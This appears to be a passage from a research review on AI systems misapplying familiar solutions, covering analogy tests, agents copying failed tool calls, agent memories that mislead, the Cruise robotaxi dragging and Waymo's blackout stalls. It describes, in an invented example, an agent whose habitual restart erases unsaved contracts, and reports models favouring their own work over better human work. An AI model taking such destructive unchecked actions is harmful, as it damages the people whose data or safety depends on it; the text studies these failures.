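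For whole stories, Lee and colleagues devised a measure called the mutual alignment score. Each word in a story has a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, and the researchers measured how similar each word in one story was to each word in another. Two words count as a match if each is the other's closest partner. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of words in the shorter story. Here is how it would work for the contract service and the freezer, with three words from each and invented similarities:

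| | switch off | spoils | samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **restart** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **erases** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **contracts** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Restart" and "switch off" are closest to each other, as are "erases" and "spoils". "Contracts" is closest to "spoils", but "spoils" is closer to "erases", so "contracts" and "spoils" don't match. The score is 2/3, even though "contracts" should correspond to "samples".

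The models had to choose between a story that was analogous to the source and one that shared more of its nouns. When they chose correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story, especially in the middle layers, but when they chose wrongly, it aligned better with the misleading story in most layers. This is a correlation, so poor alignment may accompany the errors without causing them. Unlike the second stage of MAC/FAC, the alignment score also doesn't check whether matched words have matching relations to each other.

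These failures come at a different step from the typical human failure, which is not recalling a relevant case. Most people working on the radiation problem could use the old story once they had a hint, and surface similarity then no longer mattered. Lee and colleagues' models were given both cases, so they didn't need to recall either one, but resemblance still misled them. Reminding such a model of a useful case may therefore not be enough. But the models were small and several years old, so the results don't show how often current models fail at this step.

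One remedy is to do the mapping outside the network. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model break stories into events and describe each one in general terms. "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload" and "struggle". A separate program then matched the events one to one. The general descriptions consistently improved results, and the system performed as well as language models working alone, or better. Khojasteh and colleagues note that in earlier studies, language models matched people on analogies between similar-looking stories but often scored below chance on remote ones. A model that chose the more similar-looking story, rather than guessing, would score below chance.

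### Practice within the current input

Worked examples in the input can serve the same purpose as Luchins's practice problems. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) used them in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* to look for a mental set in GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Some problems needed a full calculation, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. Others allowed a quicker method. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the two 7s cancel, so adding 5 and 9 is enough.

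Seeing the longer problems first mostly improved the models' scores on the problems with a quicker method, which is the opposite of negative transfer. When the models reasoned step by step, both Llama models rose from 50% to 67% and GPT-4o stayed at 67%. When they answered directly, GPT-4o and the larger Llama improved, while the smaller Llama went from one right answer to none. There were only six problems of each kind, so one answer changes a score by 17 points.

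Even these figures are doubtful, because the published answer key contains three mistakes. For example, it gives 11 instead of 14 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?. If the researchers graded with this key, a perfect model would score 67% on the problems with a quicker method and 83% on the others, which match the highest scores any model got.

Haq and colleagues base their claim of a mental set on the finding that models reasoning step by step took three steps on problems that people typically solve in one. But the models took three steps with or without the practice problems, so practice did not cause the extra steps. The instruction to reason step by step is a simpler explanation.

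MATH-Perturb gives better evidence that the current input can mislead a model. Some right answers became wrong when the input included a worked example whose method no longer applied. Shared words can also mislead. In *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), GPT-4 used an irrelevant statement in its reasoning in 21.1% of cases, and in 35.5% when the statement shared words with the question.

### Copying a call that has just failed

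An agent's input also includes a record of its own recent actions. When a command or tool call fails, the software running the agent usually adds the call and the error message to this record, assuming the agent will learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption in August on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models used tools in a simulated office for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files.

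Gumaan measured the probability of a particular faulty call before the agent had tried it and after the failed attempt was in the record. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The odds of each word or word fragment in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8.

An agent might repeat a failed call because it misunderstands the error or because it copies text already in its context. To distinguish these explanations, Gumaan kept the call the same and changed only the message after it. One message reported failure, one reported success, and one only acknowledged the call. Copying should make a repeat more likely after all three. If the model also understood the failure and acted on it, the increase should be much smaller after the failure message.

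| Message recorded after the call | Rise in the log-probability of repeating it (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement only | 14.5 |
| Success | 16.6 |
| Failure | 17.4 |

The acknowledgement alone accounts for 14.5 of the 17.4 points, or 83%, so most of the effect came from having the call in the context. The failure message increased the effect slightly, partly because it was longer. In a second test, in which models repaired Python programs, the error message made a repeat slightly less likely, but the tendency to copy was typically about 61 times as strong.

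Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in how the software presents failures, not in how well the models understand them. The first part is well supported. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well. But the office results don't show that the models understood the errors, since a model that did should have been less likely to repeat a call after failure than after success. Copying and poor understanding could both be present.

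Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself under different arrangements.

| Record after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description in place of the call | 16% | 33% |
| Nothing | 80% | 33% |
| Call and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

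Deleting the failure from the agent's input made things much worse. The agent always chose the most probable next word, so it wrote the same call again when given the same input. Blocking exact repeats stopped the copying but did not improve the agent's judgement. In one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end.

These repeats show that text in the input can make an action more likely whether or not it suits the situation. They are not strictly misapplied solutions, because the repeated calls had never worked. But a record of a successful restart could similarly make the agent more likely to try a restart when the contract service slows down. Gumaan's faulty calls were artificial, though, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family.

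### Architecture or training

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain what they called systematicity, a basic feature of human thought. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A program that works with symbols can handle both with almost no extra work, because it represents the sentence as a relation with two places and can put either name in either place. A network isn't guaranteed to represent the parts separately. If it doesn't, it may have to rely on how much the whole sentence resembles others it has seen.

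Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend this argument against a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built in 2023 to answer it. The network sees examples from an invented language, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. It then has to interpret a new phrase. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 random phrases, each with every pairing of words and colours. It always interpreted 51 of them correctly and always got 25 wrong, while its success on the other 24 depended on the pairing. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to generalise to was green and 16% when it was yellow.

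The network had trained on rules that produced two to eight discs, and it could not learn to produce a disc just once or to repeat it nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either. They expect people would do so easily, but did not test this.

These results concern a small network built for one task, so they are weak evidence about current language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a network can behave systematically, but they argue that network theories don't explain why human minds always do. Even if they are right, better training might still stop a model from misapplying solutions.

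The opposing view is that such failures reflect gaps in training. The strongest evidence is that extra examples fixed one of BERT's errors without any change to its architecture. In a case closely related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, BERT had treated "The judge called the lawyer" as if it implied "The lawyer called the judge". A lack of suitable examples also explains the failures involving the star and moon network, the cows on beaches and the pneumonia system.

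More data helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this with image models, whose accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on new combinations of familiar features. More pictures of the same combinations were not enough, but a wider variety of combinations helped. Similarly, the agent needs training examples in which amber alerts come from services with unsaved work.

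Model size has a less consistent effect. Larger models copied less in Gumaan's tests, but OLMo-2 relied on sentence patterns at every size. Larger models may also remember familiar solutions better, which could be why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on altered riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest models' success with impossible engineering problems fits the view that training is closing the gaps, but it doesn't show whether data, size or longer reasoning was responsible.

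Architecture still affects which rule a network learns from the same data. One of the older models that McCoy and colleagues tested received each sentence as a grammatical tree. On sentences where the second and third rules failed, it scored 6% and 11%, while two models without trees scored 3% or less. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type designed to recognise a shape wherever it appears, could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons.

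The bottleneck in *The Curious Case of Analogies* may also be partly architectural. Copying the relation into the linking word worked best in the early layers, which left more layers to process it. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a relation that forms late may have too few left to process it. Writing out intermediate steps could ease this limit, because each new word passes through all the layers again.

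The two views differ most over conditions that are missing from the training data. McCoy and colleagues tested this on a small scale by leaving some kinds of sentence out of BERT's extra examples. BERT scored 97% on one kind it had not seen, in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from the verb. But when the extra examples included passive sentences with only one of the two answers, it scored 0% on passives with the other answer. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one about passives.

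## Agents that reuse stored experience

An agent with an external memory can pick up a habit without further training. After each task, the software around the model saves a record, which may be a full log of the agent's actions and their results or a shorter lesson that a model has written from the log. When a similar task arrives, the software fetches the record and adds its text to the model's input. If the agent in the invented example works this way, its restart habit consists of a few log entries about the image service.

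To find relevant records, an agent usually compares the new task with stored records using embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a neural network. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The agent usually measures closeness with cosine similarity, the same calculation MAC/FAC uses in its first stage, but applies it to learned numbers instead of word counts. The few highest-scoring records are then added to the input as worked examples or advice.

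Surface similarity affects this search because the embedding reflects everything in the text. An alert about a slow service shares its wording, dashboard and symptoms with the old incidents, but the fact that determines whether a restart is safe takes up at most one sentence and may be missing from both texts. In their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that outdated knowledge can still appear highly relevant in this kind of search, and that it often fails without any obvious sign.

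According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, systems generally pass retrieved records to the agent without explicitly testing whether the old actions and assumptions still hold. The agent may notice a mismatch when it reads a record, but no separate step makes it look for one.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what agents do with such records. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

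Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the records the agent retrieved, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored outputs. As the stores grew, the two measures rose together, a pattern they call experience following. This correlation doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. In a more convincing test, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced its own earlier outputs with correct paths, and the agent immediately did better. When it stored every attempt, the gap between the ordinary and corrected versions also widened over time, because each copied error became a new record that the agent could copy in later tasks.

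What the agents stored therefore made a large difference.

| Attempts added to the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new experience led to worse results than storing no new ones. The last row shows a best case, because an agent in real use rarely has the right answer to check against.

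Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. Deleting these records raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were checked against the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. The drop apparently occurred because the model's mistakes led to useful records being deleted.

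Neither repair would have saved the contracts. The restarts of the image service succeeded, so they would pass any filter for success. If the agent had retrieved the restart record 20 times, with 19 harmless restarts and one disaster, the record's average success rate would still be 95%. Deleting records by their average result removes those that mislead often, but keeps one that fails only in a rare, disastrous case.

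### A procedure for the opposite goal

The agent that scored −100 in *STRATA*'s ScienceWorld example was Hermes, an open-source system with built-in memory. It was supposed to find a living thing but followed a procedure for an opposite goal, presumably finding something that isn't alive. Memory hurt Hermes across ScienceWorld as a whole. It averaged 48.3 and 55.8 with the two underlying models, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 for an agent without memory.

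STRATA is a memory system designed to avoid such mistakes. Its designers argue that a plain embedding search can't reliably separate "heat the tin until it melts" from "cool the tin until it solidifies", because the texts are so similar. They therefore tag each record with its application, operation and object. The tag score, which makes up 30% of the total score, is the number of tags the record and the task share divided by the number of distinct tags across both.

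Tags alone don't solve the problem. Suppose the task is to cool tin. The task and a record about heating tin have three different tags between them (cool, heat and tin) and share only "tin", so the record scores 1/3. A record about cooling lead also scores 1/3, because it shares only "cool". The tags favour neither record, and the rest of the text may still put the one about heating tin first.

STRATA's main protection is to link records whose operations are opposites. When a search retrieves one record, it also retrieves the linked one, with a warning not to confuse them. The scores below are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of the two underlying models. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebArena is a set of tasks on websites.

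| | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without links | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| STRATA with links added by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with links added by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

The links helped most where opposite operations are common, which suggests that they work for the intended reason. But ScienceWorld had only 23 tasks. One task whose score rises from −100 to 100 raises the average by 8.7 points, so two such tasks could account for almost all of the 18-point gain. Success also depends on whether the model follows the warning, which appeared in its input in all three trap tasks that the designers examined.

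A larger limitation is that the rule relies on a list of opposites written in advance, which has only two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair obviously covers the search for a living thing, the failure that best illustrates the problem. The rule would also not warn the agent with the contract service, because that agent performs the same operation, a restart, on both services.

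### Records that were right when the agent stored them

Li and colleagues tested whether records of successful work can mislead an agent. They gave agents 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, each with ten records drawn from a pool of 252 successes. A 14-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 72.4% without the records to 20.1% with them, and a 72-billion-parameter model's fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. The success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 78.4% to 59.7%.

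Most of the drop in success came from a small change in the simulated house, which now expected different wording for some commands. The old plans were sound, but the agents copied their outdated commands too. Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised success to 82.1% for the smaller model and 88.1% for the larger one. Shortening the records to about an eighth of their length recovered only 3 of the 52 points the smaller model had lost, but 11 of the 18 the larger model had lost, so the amount of old text may also have mattered.

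The stored solution was misapplied because it works only if the house accepts its commands, and here the house did not. This kind of mistake should be one of the easier ones to recover from, because a command that does nothing fails visibly, whereas the restart that erased the contracts looked like a success. Yet the smaller model failed four out of five tasks. That fits Gumaan's finding that text in the input can make a model repeat an action even after the action has failed.

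Li and colleagues' repair removes old instructions from the records and replaces outdated commands using a fixed list. It raised success to 81.3% and 93.3%. Like STRATA's links, it depends on someone knowing beforehand what has changed, and it doesn't update commands that aren't on the list.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

Full logs take up a lot of space, so many systems have a model condense them into short lessons and revise these as new logs come in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that the revisions often made the lessons worse. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a rule that tasks involving a change of state may need a lighter, an oven or another source of fire. This is reasonable advice for melting or boiling, but like "restart slow services", it is too broad, because other tasks in the same environment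 require freezing.

Another lesson, from ALFWorld, gradually lost its content over 200 updates. The original version was for tasks where the agent must examine one object using another, and the advice was to find both objects before moving either. By the end, the advice was to prioritise actions that directly advance the current subgoal, which any agent already does. The lesson also had 99 votes, the most of any in the memory, because the counter kept the votes for earlier versions when the text changed.

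In one experiment with grid puzzles, a stored lesson made GPT-5.4 fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve. The model went through 19 puzzles of six kinds ten times, with the correct solutions, and updated its memory after each puzzle. The memory ended up with a single strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The model then attempted a new puzzle that required erasing every object of one colour. It applied the frame strategy, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests, whereas it passed all ten without the memory.

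The model had solved all 19 original puzzles without memory, but its accuracy on them fell to 52.6%, even though it had since seen the solutions. That drop exaggerates the damage if some of the original successes were lucky. In a more reliable repeat with 33 puzzles and ten full runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update, using the same puzzles in the same order.

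| What the model did after each puzzle | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but rewrote none | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model lost some information when it first condensed a record and more when it rewrote the condensed version. When it could see earlier lessons while writing new ones, the earlier lessons also distorted the new ones.

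More capable models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When agents managed their own memories over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. Part of each fall is expected because the peak is the best of several noisy measurements.

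A faulty lesson is easy to remove once someone finds it, but it can return. One shopping agent's memory included a workflow for clicking through pages of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". Deleting that workflow raised the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini completed from 7 to 14 out of 50. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a bad rule shapes the agent's actions, which are logged, and a model that later summarises those logs may derive the same rule again. They found associations between old and new faulty rules that fit this account but don't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

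### Whether a second check would help

A natural remedy is to follow the embedding search with a closer comparison, as MAC/FAC does. *Memory Transfer Learning* tested two additions of this general kind on GPT-5-mini coding agents that used lessons from other types of programming task. In one, the search fetched 20 lessons and a language model picked the three most helpful. In the other, a language model rewrote the fetched lessons to suit the new task.

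| Method | Tasks solved (average of three benchmarks) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 58.4% |
| A model picks three of 20 lessons | 59.8% |
| A model rewrites the fetched lessons | 60.8% |
| Embedding search alone | 63.0% |

Both additions did slightly worse than the plain search. Judging by the scores, there were about 290 tasks, and the plain search solved nine more than the first addition and six more than the second. This is decent evidence that the additions didn't help, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

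It is also weak evidence against a structural check, because neither model was asked to list the conditions a lesson depends on and compare them with the new case. The first model chose lessons that seemed helpful, and a lesson can seem helpful just because it looks like the task. STRATA's tags come closer to a structural check, since they separate an agent's action from the thing it acts on, and they made a large difference. Reducing STRATA's search to a plain comparison of content embeddings lowered its average score from 75.3 to 59.3, slightly below the 62.1 that an agent without memory averaged on the same tasks.

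However, the likely reason for the coding result also applies to structural checks. *Memory Transfer Learning* suggests that at the start of a task with many steps, it is hard to anticipate which knowledge the agent will need. The contract service is an extreme case. Neither the alert nor the old log contains any information about unsaved work, so even a perfect comparison of the two would not reveal the risk. For a check to be useful, the record would have to include why the earlier restart was harmless, and the agent would have to look for the same condition in the new service just before acting.

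Li and colleagues tested something close to the first half of this. Their repaired records listed what the agent had observed before each action and what happened afterwards, and left the agent to judge whether the same circumstances held. These records did about as well as bare lists of the corrected actions. The smaller model scored 81.3% with the records and 79.1% with the lists, and the larger one scored 93.3% and 91.8%, differences that could easily be due to chance. But what an agent observed before an action is often not what made the action work. For example, a log could show that the dashboard was amber before every successful restart and still omit the reason the restarts were safe.

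### Detailed records and general lessons

STRATA describes a trade-off between concrete and abstract memories. An agent can carry out a detailed procedure directly, which makes the procedure both powerful and dangerous. A general lesson is safer but gives less help. Differences in how the old tasks relate to the new ones explain much of the apparent conflict between studies over which kind of memory is better.

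| Where the memories came from | No memory | Full logs | General lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other types of coding task (*Memory Transfer Learning*) | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |
| The same benchmarks (Wang and colleagues) | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| The same household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini (Zhang and colleagues) | 54% | 90% | 58 to 85% |
| Household tasks with outdated commands, smaller model (Li and colleagues) | 72.4% | 20.1% | 68.7 to 74.6% |

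Full logs worked best when the new tasks came from the same environment as the old ones and the details still held. General lessons worked better when the tasks were of a different type, where details such as file names and commands rarely carried over. In one case, an agent wrongly applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ program. The outdated household commands also had little effect on agents given general lessons, but they did affect ExpeL, which supplies successful logs alongside its lessons and scored 15.7%.

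One compromise is to give an agent detailed records for close matches and general lessons for distant ones. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, with a second model trained to write the memories. The system raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on household tasks from 55.0% to 79.3%, while raw logs raised it only to 67.1%. In ScienceWorld, where conditions vary more, raw logs slightly lowered the same model's score, from 19.2 to 17.6. The researchers used only lessons from failures there, because summaries of successes often hurt performance.

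But this rule is weak when situations are only superficially similar. Because it measures closeness by similarity, the contract service would count as a very close match for the image service. The agent would therefore receive the exact restart commands, when a general lesson about protecting data would have been more useful.

Wang and colleagues' agent instead keeps its full logs, writes general guidance only when a new task arrives, and discards that guidance afterwards. It decides how to use the logs based on past results on similar tasks, and sometimes supplies them without guidance. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, it succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, more than with either kind of memory in the table. Discarding the guidance was better than storing it by 3 to 28 points in the four settings where the researchers compared the two. The logs preserve details that a summary might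 drop, and the model writes the guidance with the new task in view. However, the guidance can include only conditions that the logs contain.

Memory is still useful on the whole. Even the stored lessons in Wang and colleagues' study, the weakest kind of memory they compared, scored 8 points higher than a standard agent that kept nothing between tasks. With records in the current wording, Li and colleagues' smaller model improved from 72.4% to 79.9% in the household and from 25.5% to 38.3% in ScienceWorld. The coding agents gained an average of 3.7 points from lessons about unrelated tasks, mostly by learning general working habits such as inspecting the code first and writing a quick test for each fix. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the cases where memory turned a failure into a success. Such habits carry over well because they depend on few conditions, and several of them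 are ways of checking a solution before relying on it.

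## What deployed systems and real work show

Researchers who build tests decide in advance which condition to change, but in real use a system can meet a change its designers never imagined, sometimes when a person's safety is at stake. Accidents and real work therefore reveal failures that tests miss.

An accident in a deployed system usually has no control case. The company that built the system tends to hold the logs and choose what to publish. Because incidents become public when they do harm, they don't show how often the same solution works. Two of the best-documented cases involve driverless taxis, whose operators have to answer to regulators.

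### A robotaxi pulls over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco with no passengers. A woman had walked across its lane against the pedestrian signal and stopped in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath.

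The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report. Times here count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's software predicts paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but does not consider that they might collide. |
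| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h. The software records a side collision. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 12 km/h. |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
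| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres. |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes software designed to pull the car out of traffic after many collisions and keep it where it was after others. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. The software determined the side from where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. When the car hit a woman, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

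Exponent found that after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The car pulled over even though the software was already allowing for the possibility that it had hit someone, so a failure to recognise the woman as a person was not the cause.

A second error contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move.

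A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. It eventually stopped the car because of the spinning wheel, but never recognised that a person was trapped. Had it not stopped then, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres, as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

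These accounts are not fully independent of Cruise. Exponent relied on the company's data, and Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. But the most relevant finding, that the software chose the wrong manoeuvre, is unfavourable to Cruise, and the company admitted it when it recalled the software.

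### Written rules and learned predictions

Pulling over after a minor side collision gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software judged this from the side of the impact, which would usually indicate where the person was, rather than checking directly.

In this sense the robotaxi misapplied a solution, but not one it had learned. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car "was programmed" to pull over after a side impact. A system with no learned parts could have followed the same rule and made the same mistake. The accident therefore illustrates the pattern well but isn't evidence that training causes it.

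Exponent identifies one part of the system as learned, the model that predicted how people and vehicles would move. It correctly predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with a California rule that requires drivers to take care around people in crosswalks. When she stopped in the next lane, the software checked whether she or the Nissan might cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. Redactions cover much of the description of how the car perceived its surroundings and planned its movements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest of the system was learned.

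The accident was also a perception error, since the rule did what its designers intended for a side collision, but the software acted without confirming that it had described the collision correctly. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already pulling over when Cruise's remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

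### Waiting for help in a blackout

Two years later, robotaxis from Waymo, a competitor, caused trouble by waiting for remote help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked well in smaller outages, but this time there were too many at once. In its response to the utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first hours. Around 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections while waiting for answers, and Waymo suspended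 service at about 5:55 pm.

A queue can go from harmless to serious quite suddenly. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 8, nobody waits long. But if the cars send 14, the queue grows by 4 a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then waits 12 minutes.

Waymo's account thus supports treating this as a misapplied solution. Asking for confirmation works if someone answers promptly, which is likely when a few lights fail but not when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. To a single car, a dark light in a citywide blackout looks much like any other dark light, even though the queue of requests elsewhere has grown longer.

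The harm from the waiting is harder to estimate. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), however, the city's transport agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also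 can't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted, because Waymo treats those details as confidential.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an internal alert. The alert is closer to a direct check on whether to wait, because it responds to the build-up of requests that makes waiting a bad idea.

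The two cases show why a general rule about caution isn't enough. Fortune (2025) notes that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. Waiting for a human would have been much safer for the Cruise car, but for Waymo's fleet, the condition that made waiting work no longer held.

### Reused ideas in office work

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their work by the standards it applies to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

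A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models. None reached the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on average than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two are nearly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so real work can expose differences that don't appear in standard tests.

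On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also struggled to identify the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Settling for a first attempt resembles the behavior of the chess players who found a familiar checkmate and then missed a shorter one. A model that commits to the first idea it retrieves is unlikely to discover that the idea doesn't suit the task.

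But a model can reuse an idea without misapplying it. An unoriginal research plan may be sound and still lose marks because the grader wanted something new. It is then more like Luchins's long method on a critical problem. A model might also stop after one attempt because its training rewarded finishing quickly, or because it can't tell which of two attempts is better. Its preference for its own work fits the second explanation. Employees may also know things about the organisation's past work and priorities that the model would have to discover.

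To connect these results to misapplied solutions, graders would have to identify the conditions each reused idea depended on and check whether the new task met them. As with the medical questions in M-ARC, they would also need matching tasks where the familiar idea was right, to distinguish habit from a general lack of skill.

### Questions for an investigator

An investigator needs to answer several questions before calling an incident a misapplied solution. The two robotaxi cases show how the answers can differ.

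| Question | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In which cases was the solution suitable? | Side collisions with nobody under the car | Isolated dark lights and smaller outages |
| Which condition no longer held? | The space under the car was clear | Remote workers could answer promptly |
| Why did the system use the solution anyway? | It mistook a frontal collision for a side one | Each dark light could prompt a request, whatever the state of the queue |
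| Was there evidence that the condition had failed? | Yes, from a camera and later a spinning wheel | Yes, in the number of requests, but not at any one intersection |
| Did the failed condition cause the harm? | It made the pull-over dangerous, though a correct map might have prevented the movement | In part, since the power cut also caused congestion |
| Where did the solution come from? | A rule written by engineers | A protocol set by the company |

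The third question matters because a system can apply the wrong solution for reasons other than resemblance. An agent might restart the service with the unsaved contracts because a manager told it to restart every slow service, or because it restarts services at random. The investigator has to find out whether the agent retrieved a past case, or whether its behaviour changes when the new case looks less familiar.

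The fourth question distinguishes a system that ignored evidence from one that never had it. The agent in the invented example never had any, so the investigator would also need to ask whether it could have checked for unsaved work.

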